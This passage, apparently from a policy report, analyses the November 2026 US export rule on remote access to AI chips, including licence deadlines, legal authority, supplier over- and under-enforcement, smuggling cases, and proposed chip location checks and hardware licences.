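The new section has an exception for data centers that supply computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", but the exporter must tell BIS about the arrangement. Under the definition WilmerHale quotes, the developer must design and use the system exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify.

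Both uses of "exclusively" narrow the exception to section 744.24. A Chinese retailer that runs its recommendations on 1,000 H100s in Thailand could use the exception, but not if it also trained a customer service chatbot on those chips at night. The seller reports the arrangement to BIS, but it would have to learn about the chatbot from the data center or the retailer. Some newer recommender systems contain generative models, and Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says the exception doesn't cover those systems.

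BIS can also require a licence regardless of what the seller knows. It does this by writing to the company, or amending the regulations, to say that specified items going to certain people or places present an unacceptable risk of ending up in restricted use. If American intelligence services learn that a neocloud is lying about its customers, for example, BIS can stop the seller's shipments without waiting for the seller to find out, and the seller no longer has to judge the neocloud's paperwork.

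### Five countries and the foundries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk that buyers there will divert chips to restricted users higher than normal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a licence is required for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions among certain preapproved entities.

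In the five countries, a buyer is exempt if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor there needs one. The exemption doesn't cover section 744.24, so the American company still has to screen its customers. Its advantage may not last, since the president has spoken of restricting American companies' data centers abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear what policy might follow.

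The Commerce Department can extend the requirement to more countries. According to The Vanguard USA, the department also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia shared these figures, BIS could compare them with what sellers report.

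The rule restricts Chinese-designed chips through the companies that manufacture and package them. These companies must already presume that certain advanced logic chips are meant for data centers and need a licence. The rule removes some of the ways a manufacturer can overcome that presumption, unless the designer is on BIS's approved list or qualifies as "authorized". Designers from most allied countries and Taiwan can qualify, but Holland & Knight points out that those headquartered in Israel can't. Israeli designers that BIS hasn't already approved face immediate disruption from a provision aimed mainly at China.

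### The deadline of 17 February 2027

A data center that was already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so the operator depends on BIS to process its application in time. Shipments already on their way on 19 November had a separate 30-day grace period.

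The rule doesn't define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. This is the most natural reading, since a lower figure would require a licence for existing customers that new customers don't need. But an operator that serves a Chinese company with 10 million TPP can't be sure. Applying for a licence it doesn't need draws BIS's attention to a lawful business, but if it doesn't apply and BIS reads the phrase more broadly, it could lose access to new chips.

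It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the TPP available to all its restricted customers. If three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 150 B200s from the same data center, each has access to 5.4 million TPP, for a total of 16.2 million. The rule's wording is access "to or for companies", and the plural suggests that the operator should use the total. However, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises the test as access for a single restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't clearly resolve the point and advises companies to document how they count.

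The rule's purpose gives reasons both for and against counting customers separately. Three start-ups that each train a small model are less of a concern than one company that trains a larger one. But separate counting would let a single group divide its demand among companies that appear unrelated. BIS could solve most of this problem by combining the demand of only those customers that share an owner or work on the same project.

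Companies can raise these questions in their comments, but the comment period closes only 29 days before the licence deadline. Operators will probably have to decide whether to apply before BIS publishes any answers.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The legal dispute is about whether BIS can control a service under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the export law that gives the agency its powers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the agency's earlier position to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS repeated in 2014. The opinion said that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to BIS regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The user sends in a job and gets back a result, while the machine stays where it is.

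The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS lobbied for, would amend the 2018 law to let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to controlled technology, including AI chips. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill had not passed the Senate or become law when BIS issued its rule. WilmerHale notes that Congress described the bill as an expansion of the agency's authority, which implies that BIS did not already have the power to restrict remote access.

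BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The best argument for this is that section 744.24 requires a licence for chips, not for computing time. BIS has long restricted exports of goods according to what the buyer will do with them, for example if they might go into a missile. On this view, remote access by a Chinese company is another restricted use, so the seller needs a licence to export a chip for it. The earlier opinions concerned whether the cloud service was an export, so BIS could stand by them and still control the hardware. Its request to Congress doesn't prove that it lacked the power, since an agency may ask for explicit authority to avoid a lawsuit.

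This argument works well when a seller ships new chips to a data center it knows will serve a Chinese customer. It is somewhat weaker when an operator takes on such a customer years later, because nobody is shipping anything. BIS still has some support in that case, because its regulations already define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, even if the item doesn't move. The operator would reply that it still owns and runs the chips, and that only the buyer of its service has changed.

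The 90-day requirement for existing customers has the weakest legal basis. The operator exports nothing, and its customers and the use of its chips stay the same. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The requirement comes close to licensing the service itself, which the earlier opinions placed outside the regulations.

BIS may be able to enforce the requirement without winning that argument. The stated consequence of ignoring the requirement is "future export restrictions", and nobody disputes that BIS can control future chip exports. An operator that wants to expand therefore has a strong reason to comply, even if its lawyers think the requirement is invalid. An operator that already has all the chips it needs has much less to lose, so it is more likely to challenge the requirement.

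The Remote Access Security Act would largely end the dispute over future rentals if Congress passed it. The Senate would have to act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, or supporters would have to reintroduce the bill in the next one. The Act would help less with BIS's claims about the years since 2023, because a court would still have to decide what the regulations meant at the time.

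## Do intermediaries enforce too much or too little?

A supplier that screens its customers can mistakenly refuse a lawful customer or serve a prohibited one. Which mistake it makes more often depends largely on the consequences it faces for each.

### What each mistake costs the supplier

Suppose a server maker earns $2 million on an order, and a lawful buyer gains $3 million from the machines. If the buyer is a front for a forbidden customer, the sale does $50 million of harm to the public. The table gives invented figures for two such orders.

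| | Strict enforcement, respectable buyer | Lax enforcement, suspicious buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the buyer is a front | 2% | 40% |
| Chance that the government catches a wrongful sale | 50% | 1% |
| Cost to the supplier if caught | $500 million | $100 million |
| Supplier's expected penalty | $5 million | $0.4 million |
| Supplier's profit | $2 million | $2 million |
| Supplier's decision | refuse | sell |
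| Expected harm to the public | $1 million | $20 million |
| Expected gain from lawful trade | $4.9 million | $3 million |

The supplier decides badly under both strict and lax enforcement. Strict enforcement leads it to turn away a buyer who is almost certainly lawful. Under lax enforcement, it would profit even from selling to a buyer it knew to be a front, because the expected penalty would be only $1 million.

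A better-chosen penalty removes most, but not all, of the problem. Suppose the expected penalty for a wrongful sale equals the harm, $50 million, and a buyer has a 6 percent chance of being a front. The supplier expects to lose $3 million in penalties and earn $2 million from the sale, so it refuses. Yet the sale would bring an expected $4.7 million in lawful gains against $3 million in harm. The supplier still refuses because it doesn't receive the buyer's share of those gains.

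The supplier can also investigate the customer. In the strict case, a $300,000 check that exposes nine in ten front companies would cut the expected penalty to about $0.5 million, making the sale worthwhile. If the order earned only $200,000, the check would cost more than the order earned, so the supplier would refuse without investigating. Small customers are therefore the most likely to lose service.

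### Refusals after the November 2026 rule

Nvidia limited its customers' Chinese business before the remote access rule appeared. Its staff told cloud partners verbally that at least 51 percent of their services under new contracts must go to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. UA.News' *Nvidia will not sell chips to clients renting out more than 50%* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that described the policy as a refusal to sell to anyone who rented more than 50 percent of their AI chips to Chinese companies.

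After the rule, chip sellers reportedly lowered the limit to zero. According to Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, CNBC reported on 26 November that the sellers had warned neoclouds not to expect more Nvidia chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese firms. CNBC's report also relies on two unnamed sources, and Hindustan Times adds that neither Nvidia nor BIS immediately responded to CNBC.

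If the report is right, the sellers are refusing business that the rule allows. A neocloud could rent 300 of Nvidia's B200 chips to a Chinese company and stay under the threshold of 12 million TPP, and BIS can license larger rentals. But a seller can't easily tell whether the rental has grown to 340 chips, which would exceed the threshold, and it risks a penalty if it ships chips without getting adequate answers from the data center. Compliance with a ban on all Chinese customers is much easier to check. The ban also costs the seller little as long as other buyers want the chips, because the neocloud and its tenant bear the loss.

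Nobody has published an estimate of how much lawful business this has stopped. Such an estimate would exclude the largest deals, because a seller that refuses them without a licence is doing what the rule intends. Tom's Hardware mentions one such deal, an agreement by Tencent to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, which is far above the threshold. Excessive enforcement affects Chinese customers with modest needs and the neoclouds that serve them.

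Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Hindustan Times that compliance shouldn't be a significant burden, since it can be as simple as collecting basic information about customers. That may be true of the paperwork, but the sellers seem more worried about what happens if the information is wrong.

A safe harbour would address that worry by protecting a company from penalties if it took specified steps, even if the customer lied. Under the present rule, sellers must judge for themselves how much checking is enough. BIS could, for example, let a seller rely on a data center's signed statement that all its restricted customers together have access to less than 12 million TPP. The seller's expected penalty in the case of the respectable buyer in the table would then fall from $5 million to almost nothing. But sellers might collect signatures and stop looking,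 so the protection should not apply where a seller had other evidence of a restricted use.

The Financial Times also reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The story, republished by CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, cites three unnamed people, who said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters repeated the report without independently confirming it, in an article Business Standard carried as *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries*.

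The law may explain much of this halt, since most buyers in those four countries now need a licence. Nvidia would be going further than the law requires if it also stopped shipments to exempt American buyers, or continued the halt once licences were available. Brazil faces the same requirement but does not appear in the report, perhaps because few orders were bound for it.

The uncertainty had already spread to lenders. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for a licence. Two of the newspaper's sources said the disruption had affected Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project. They have no duties under the rule, but they stood to lose their money if Aolani lost its chips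 or its customer.

### Prices inside and outside China

Some of the unwanted chips went up for sale. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that one seller had given the rule as its reason for selling, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. The offers involved thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips.

The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The figures come from an index by Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, and were reported in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg article in The Business Times. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to place it in the United States. But he also said prices had already been falling during October,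 so the rule may not explain the whole 7 percent drop. A year earlier, the same chip rented for $4.55 an hour.

Three chip resellers told the South China Morning Post that a server with eight B300s cost about $3 million in China, nearly 50 percent more than a few months before (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market*, 2026). Similar servers sell for $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. One reseller said that rental prices in China had risen by almost 10 percent since mid-November.

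The gap suggests that the controls are keeping chips scarce in China. It also lets a smuggler earn at least $1.8 million per server before expenses. As renting chips abroad gets harder, Chinese developers will pay more to have them smuggled in, and dishonest suppliers will gain more from not asking questions.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it was diverting chips to China. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list a month later, according to an official statement reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*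 (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, which is still open. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records, so the request may have mattered more than Nvidia's own screening. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, after questioning Nvidia's general counsel, thought the company probably had the controls of a video game chip maker. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators he believed that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

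In November 2025, five months after the "no sell" decision, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that when senators pressed him on this, he said his statements had been truthful and that he had learned of the decision only later, though he couldn't recall when. At the same hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia's board is also investigating whether he shared company or national security information with a Megaspeed executive during a romantic relationship, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Is Back at Nvidia. Major Investigations Still Surround Him*. Huang told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information.

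An internal list doesn't warn other suppliers. The government's public equivalent is the Entity List, and the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to it on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling. Until then, a server maker that checked only that list would have found nothing against Megaspeed. *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that the department had added nobody since October 2025. The United States had held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

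A government list therefore works as a screening tool only if officials keep it current even when doing so is diplomatically awkward. In the meantime, BIS can warn individual suppliers by letter. One advantage of a public list over a private one is that a listed company can petition the government for removal, while a company on Nvidia's internal list can only ask Nvidia to reconsider. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions is among the seven, calls the listing a mistake, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. The article also notes that a listing doesn't prove a crime.

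### Moonshot and the diverted servers

The allegation against Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, comes from the White House. In July 2026 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Moonshot had not publicly responded by the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). By November, Fedasiuk was repeating the White House's claim about training in Thailand without the word "likely".

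Even if the allegation is true, the Thai data center may not have failed to enforce any rule. In July, most companies believed such rentals were lawful, though BIS now considers some of these rentals unlawful. But buying the servers would have required a licence.

The criminal cases are firmer evidence that intermediaries enforce too little. The largest began in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers to China without licences. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, the $2.5 billion in the headlines is the value of all the servers a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025.

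One of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty and his trial was set for 2 November 2026, while a sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The charges against both men are unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant, and after an independent review it said its current senior management had not known of the scheme.

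SlashGear's *Feds Accuse Texas Company Of Sending American AI Tech To China* reports a guilty plea in another case, which involved about $160 million of chips, some exported and some stopped on the way. Clough's (2026) *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, prosecutors in October charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore, charges they have yet to prove.

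These defendants are individuals and small traders, not chip designers or large server makers, so the cases have done little to raise the penalty that a major supplier can expect. In some cases, a supplier may have been a victim. *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* (Gao and Hawkins) reports that Singapore charged three men in 2025 with misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would use their servers. Heavier fines would give a deceived supplier a reason to investigate more, but also a reason to refuse honest buyers in the same region.

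The Super Micro case shows how audits meant to catch false paperwork can fail. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers before a Commerce Department inspection and used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto them. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* describes how the defendants allegedly deceived Super Micro's own auditors as well. If this is true, the government inspection did no better than the private checks. An inspector who switched on a random sample would have discovered that the machines didn't work. Auditors also need to visit without notice, and someone other than the supplier should choose them.

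Screening can be too strict with some customers and too lax with others. Sellers can easily refuse a Chinese company that rents compute under its own name, while a smuggler with a Malaysian address and forged documents passes their checks. If sellers turn away more of the companies that use their own names, some of those companies will go to smugglers.

### The experience of banks

American banks have kept records for investigators since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and they now also verify customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. A bank that misses a money launderer may pay a very large fine, but filing an unnecessary report or closing an account costs it little.

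The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, received 4.6 million of them in fiscal year 2023, or about 12,600 a day. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). About 72 percent had used reports filed under the Act in investigations between 2015 and 2018, but the survey doesn't show what share of the reports anyone found useful.

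More reports can leave the authorities with less information, as Előd Takáts showed with a formal model in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). If the fine for failing to report is too high, banks report transactions that they barely suspect, and investigators can't pick out the serious ones. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. Cloud providers could likewise send BIS too many weak reports if it punished them every time they missed a customer they should have reported and charged nothing for pointless warnings.

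Banks also drop customers. British firms told the Financial Conduct Authority, their regulator, that they had closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17. Criminals were using some of those accounts, so the increase doesn't measure mistaken closures. The US Government Accountability Office's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) estimated that 80 percent of banks along the Mexican border limited or didn't offer accounts to customers in high-risk categories, because such customers drew closer attention from regulators.

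Despite all this, banks missed serious crime. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, it had left 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years, while criminal networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts.

Computing differs from banking in several ways. A large bank has millions of customers and relies on software to flag a few of them, whereas a cloud provider has few customers that use thousands of chips and can assign a person to each. Banks also act on suspicion that a customer is laundering money, while a supplier can often establish where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. Both differences should make wrongful refusals easier to avoid in computing. However, a customer that one bank rejects can usually try many others, while few companies can supply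 a large cluster. The authorities also can't undo the training of a model, whereas they can sometimes freeze stolen money.

A bank can also report a suspicious customer and keep the account open while officials investigate. That would be too risky for a chip sale, which nobody can reverse, but it would suit cloud rentals. BIS could let providers report a suspicious tenant and continue the service for a fixed period while officials decide.

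American law shields banks from civil lawsuits over their reports of suspicious activity. Since 2021, it has also protected them from penalties for keeping an account open when federal law enforcement asks them to in writing. Extending this second protection to cloud providers would let them keep serving a suspected front company while investigators traced its owners.

Customers who lose a bank account have some recourse too. For accounts opened since late April 2026, British payment firms must generally give 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing one, with exceptions where they suspect serious crime. A neocloud that a chip seller turns away has no comparable right under the November rule, and BIS has made no decision that the neocloud could appeal. BIS could offer one by ruling on request whether a particular company counts as restricted and letting every seller rely on the answer.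 A seller could still refuse for commercial reasons, but it could no longer give the rule as its reason. The ruling would have to come within weeks to be useful, because a company that waits six months for permission will already have lost its place in the queue for chips.

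## Could chip suppliers build the limit into the hardware?

Sellers usually don't know what happens to their chips after delivery. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that provide evidence of where they are and how their owners use them, or that stop working when the owner lacks permission. The proposals range from software that Nvidia already gives its customers to circuits that no one has built.

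### Location checks

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that GPS signals can be forged and often can't get through a data center's walls. The main alternative uses "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip, and the landmark times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be.

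Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of delay accounts for at most 150 kilometres of distance. Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. The chip is at most 8 × 150 = 1,200 kilometres away. Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or further north in China.

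A slow reply proves much less, because after 20 milliseconds the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes both Johor and Hong Kong. The delay could mean that somebody moved the chip or that the network was busy, so the landmark has to try again or compare results with other landmarks. The delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 2 milliseconds and the landmark doesn't subtract it, the estimated maximum distance is 300 kilometres too large. Near China the margins are small. Bangkok is about 800 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 5 milliseconds to show that the chip was outside China.

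Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, so assuming 100 kilometres per millisecond would give a tighter limit on a chip's distance from a landmark. This is riskier, because an unusually fast connection could then make a distant chip look closer than it is.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that location verification using only software seemed feasible and fairly cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary prototype has since worked on H100s. It cites estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. At the prices quoted earlier, a smuggler could earn $12.5 million on about seven B300 servers.

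Nvidia now has a product of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers is enough to estimate which country a chip is in. Participation was optional at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought this made the tool unlikely to stop smuggling.

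Nvidia has since required some customers to use the tool. In early November 2026, Exame reported that new cloud partners in Southeast Asia had to use it, and on 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as Tencent agreed to lease from Oracle in one deal. Nvidia has not said what happens to a neocloud that refuses to use it.

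A smuggler won't install the program, so the system mainly works by revealing which chips are missing. That requires a record of where every chip should be. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. The check can't begin until someone connects the chip to a network, so a stolen chip looks the same as one waiting in a warehouse unless the rules set a date by which the buyer must switch it on.

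### Signed records of use

Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how well the connections between them perform. On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, it adds a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine and nobody has altered its configuration, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

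This falls short of a certified count of the operations in a training run. For that, each chip would have to add up its own work and sign the total so that the owner couldn't change it, and someone would have to combine the totals from thousands of chips. Meters that do this exist only as designs. They would be most useful where a developer owns its data center.

### Limits on linking chips

A designer could make large training runs impractical by restricting how chips exchange results with each other, and Nvidia once sold a crude version of this limit. The American export rules of October 2022 were based partly on how fast a chip could communicate with others, so Nvidia offered Chinese buyers the A800, a version of the A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The slower links made large clusters less efficient but did not limit their size. BIS dropped link speed from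 its test in October 2023.

A more precise design, which nobody has turned into a product, would let each chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed list of other chips. A group of 256 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about 3.1 years to perform 10^25 operations and 31 years to perform 10^26. A developer could try to join several groups over ordinary networks, so the designer would have to restrict those connections too, without cutting the chips off from their data. The limit would also do little to restrict the use of finished models, because each group could run its own copy.

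### Licences that expire

The strongest proposals would stop a chip from working unless somebody renews its permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. When the chip starts, it checks for a stored licence. The licence states a compute allowance and carries the regulator's cryptographic signature. If the signature is genuine and the licence is unused, the chip runs normally and deducts its clock cycles from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs another licence, and the owner can store several in advance to avoid interruptions.

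Clock cycles pass whether or not the chip is doing useful work, so the allowance in effect limits chip-hours. A licence for 30 days on an H100 permits at most 2.6 × 10^21 operations on 16-bit numbers. A training run of 10^26 operations would need at least 39,000 of these licences, or about 98,000 at 40 percent utilisation. A regulator could prevent the run by not issuing that many licences to one developer.

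The scheme fails if the owner can replace the firmware with an older version that doesn't check for a licence. H100s appear to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is probably too weak and that new chips could be necessary.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a chip. Thousands of small security circuits, spread among the ordinary ones, would each control a simple but essential operation. Each circuit would generate a unique number, which the owner would send to the authority that grants permission. The circuit would keep its operation running only if it had recently received approval. The authority could therefore shut down a chip by withholding approval, even if the chip were in an unknown place with no internet connection. To defeat the design, an attacker would have to disable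 most of the security circuits without damaging the logic around them.

If such a chip were secure enough, regulators would no longer need to know where it was, because it would be useless anywhere without a licence.

### Who holds the control

| Mechanism | Stage in December 2026 | Who holds the control |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Product | Nvidia runs the servers, and customers can show BIS the results in an audit |
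| Signed record of use | Product for general activity, design for a certified count | Whoever receives the records |
| Limit on linking | Slower links sold in the past, partner lists only a design | The chip designer, which sets the limit before the sale |
| Expiring licence | Design | Whoever signs the renewals |

With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia collects the evidence, judges it, and can stop selling to a neocloud whose chips have gone missing. Enforcement therefore requires Nvidia to act against its own customers, and suppliers are least reliable when they have to do that. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS, rather than chip companies, run the landmarks and the servers that receive the reports.

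If a regulator signs the licences, the chip designer only supplies the hardware. Nvidia's willingness to cut off its largest customer wouldn't matter, because Nvidia wouldn't handle the renewals. The limit works much like a direct one, since the regulator gives or refuses permission to the chip's owner. If the government told Nvidia to sign the renewals instead, the same chip would enforce a delegated limit.

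### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a requirement for location checks, but not for any of the stronger mechanisms. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

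The revised text, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to issue a final rule. Any data center AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would then need a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to verify whether someone has diverted it to an embargoed country. The mechanism does not have to be built into the chip. It could be periodic on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips, or a delay-based check.

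Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, which CSET considers essential, and make firms throughout the supply chain provide the information. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March version as requiring verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so a reluctant department could recommend very little. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. Commerce could require unannounced audits in its rule, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case are a good reason to do so.

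Supporters chose the defense bill because Congress passes one every year. The House approved its version 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House version had nothing comparable to the Senate's proposed ban on exporting some of the most powerful chips to China. According to Mondaq, the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two related bills through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's managers put forward together.

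On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval negotiators needed to put all three bills in the final package, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They also said that the bills had changed little. The negotiators had not yet published the final text and the package still had to pass, so suppliers had no duties under the Act in early December.

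As introduced in the House, the AI Overwatch Act, a related bill, would make a supplier that needs a licence for certain sales to China wait at least 30 days while Congress decides whether to block the sale. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House has added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers. Depending on the final wording, these could put duties like those in the November remote access rule into a statute.

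Location checks do little to enforce the remote access rule. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips in Johor, every chip is where it should be, and the seller still has to find out who is using them.

### Can the checks withstand tampering?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this. Nvidia's rollout of Fleet Intelligence suggests that basic checks are feasible, but not that they can withstand a determined smuggler.

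An adversary might distort the delay, take over a landmark, or extract the secret key from a chip in its possession. More landmarks and cautious assumptions about signal speed reduce the risk from distorted delays. To address stolen keys, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that each chip be recognised by features of its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

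CSET accepts that location checks have significant shortcomings, but expects them to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, provided that inspectors follow up in person. This is a reasonable standard for a location check, since a missed chip is one lost lead among many. Licences meant to prevent a dangerous training run have to meet a higher standard. Unlocking the tens of thousands of chips needed for a frontier run would be slow and expensive if an attacker had to open and alter each one, but a single successful software attack could unlock them all.

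### Foreign buyers' distrust

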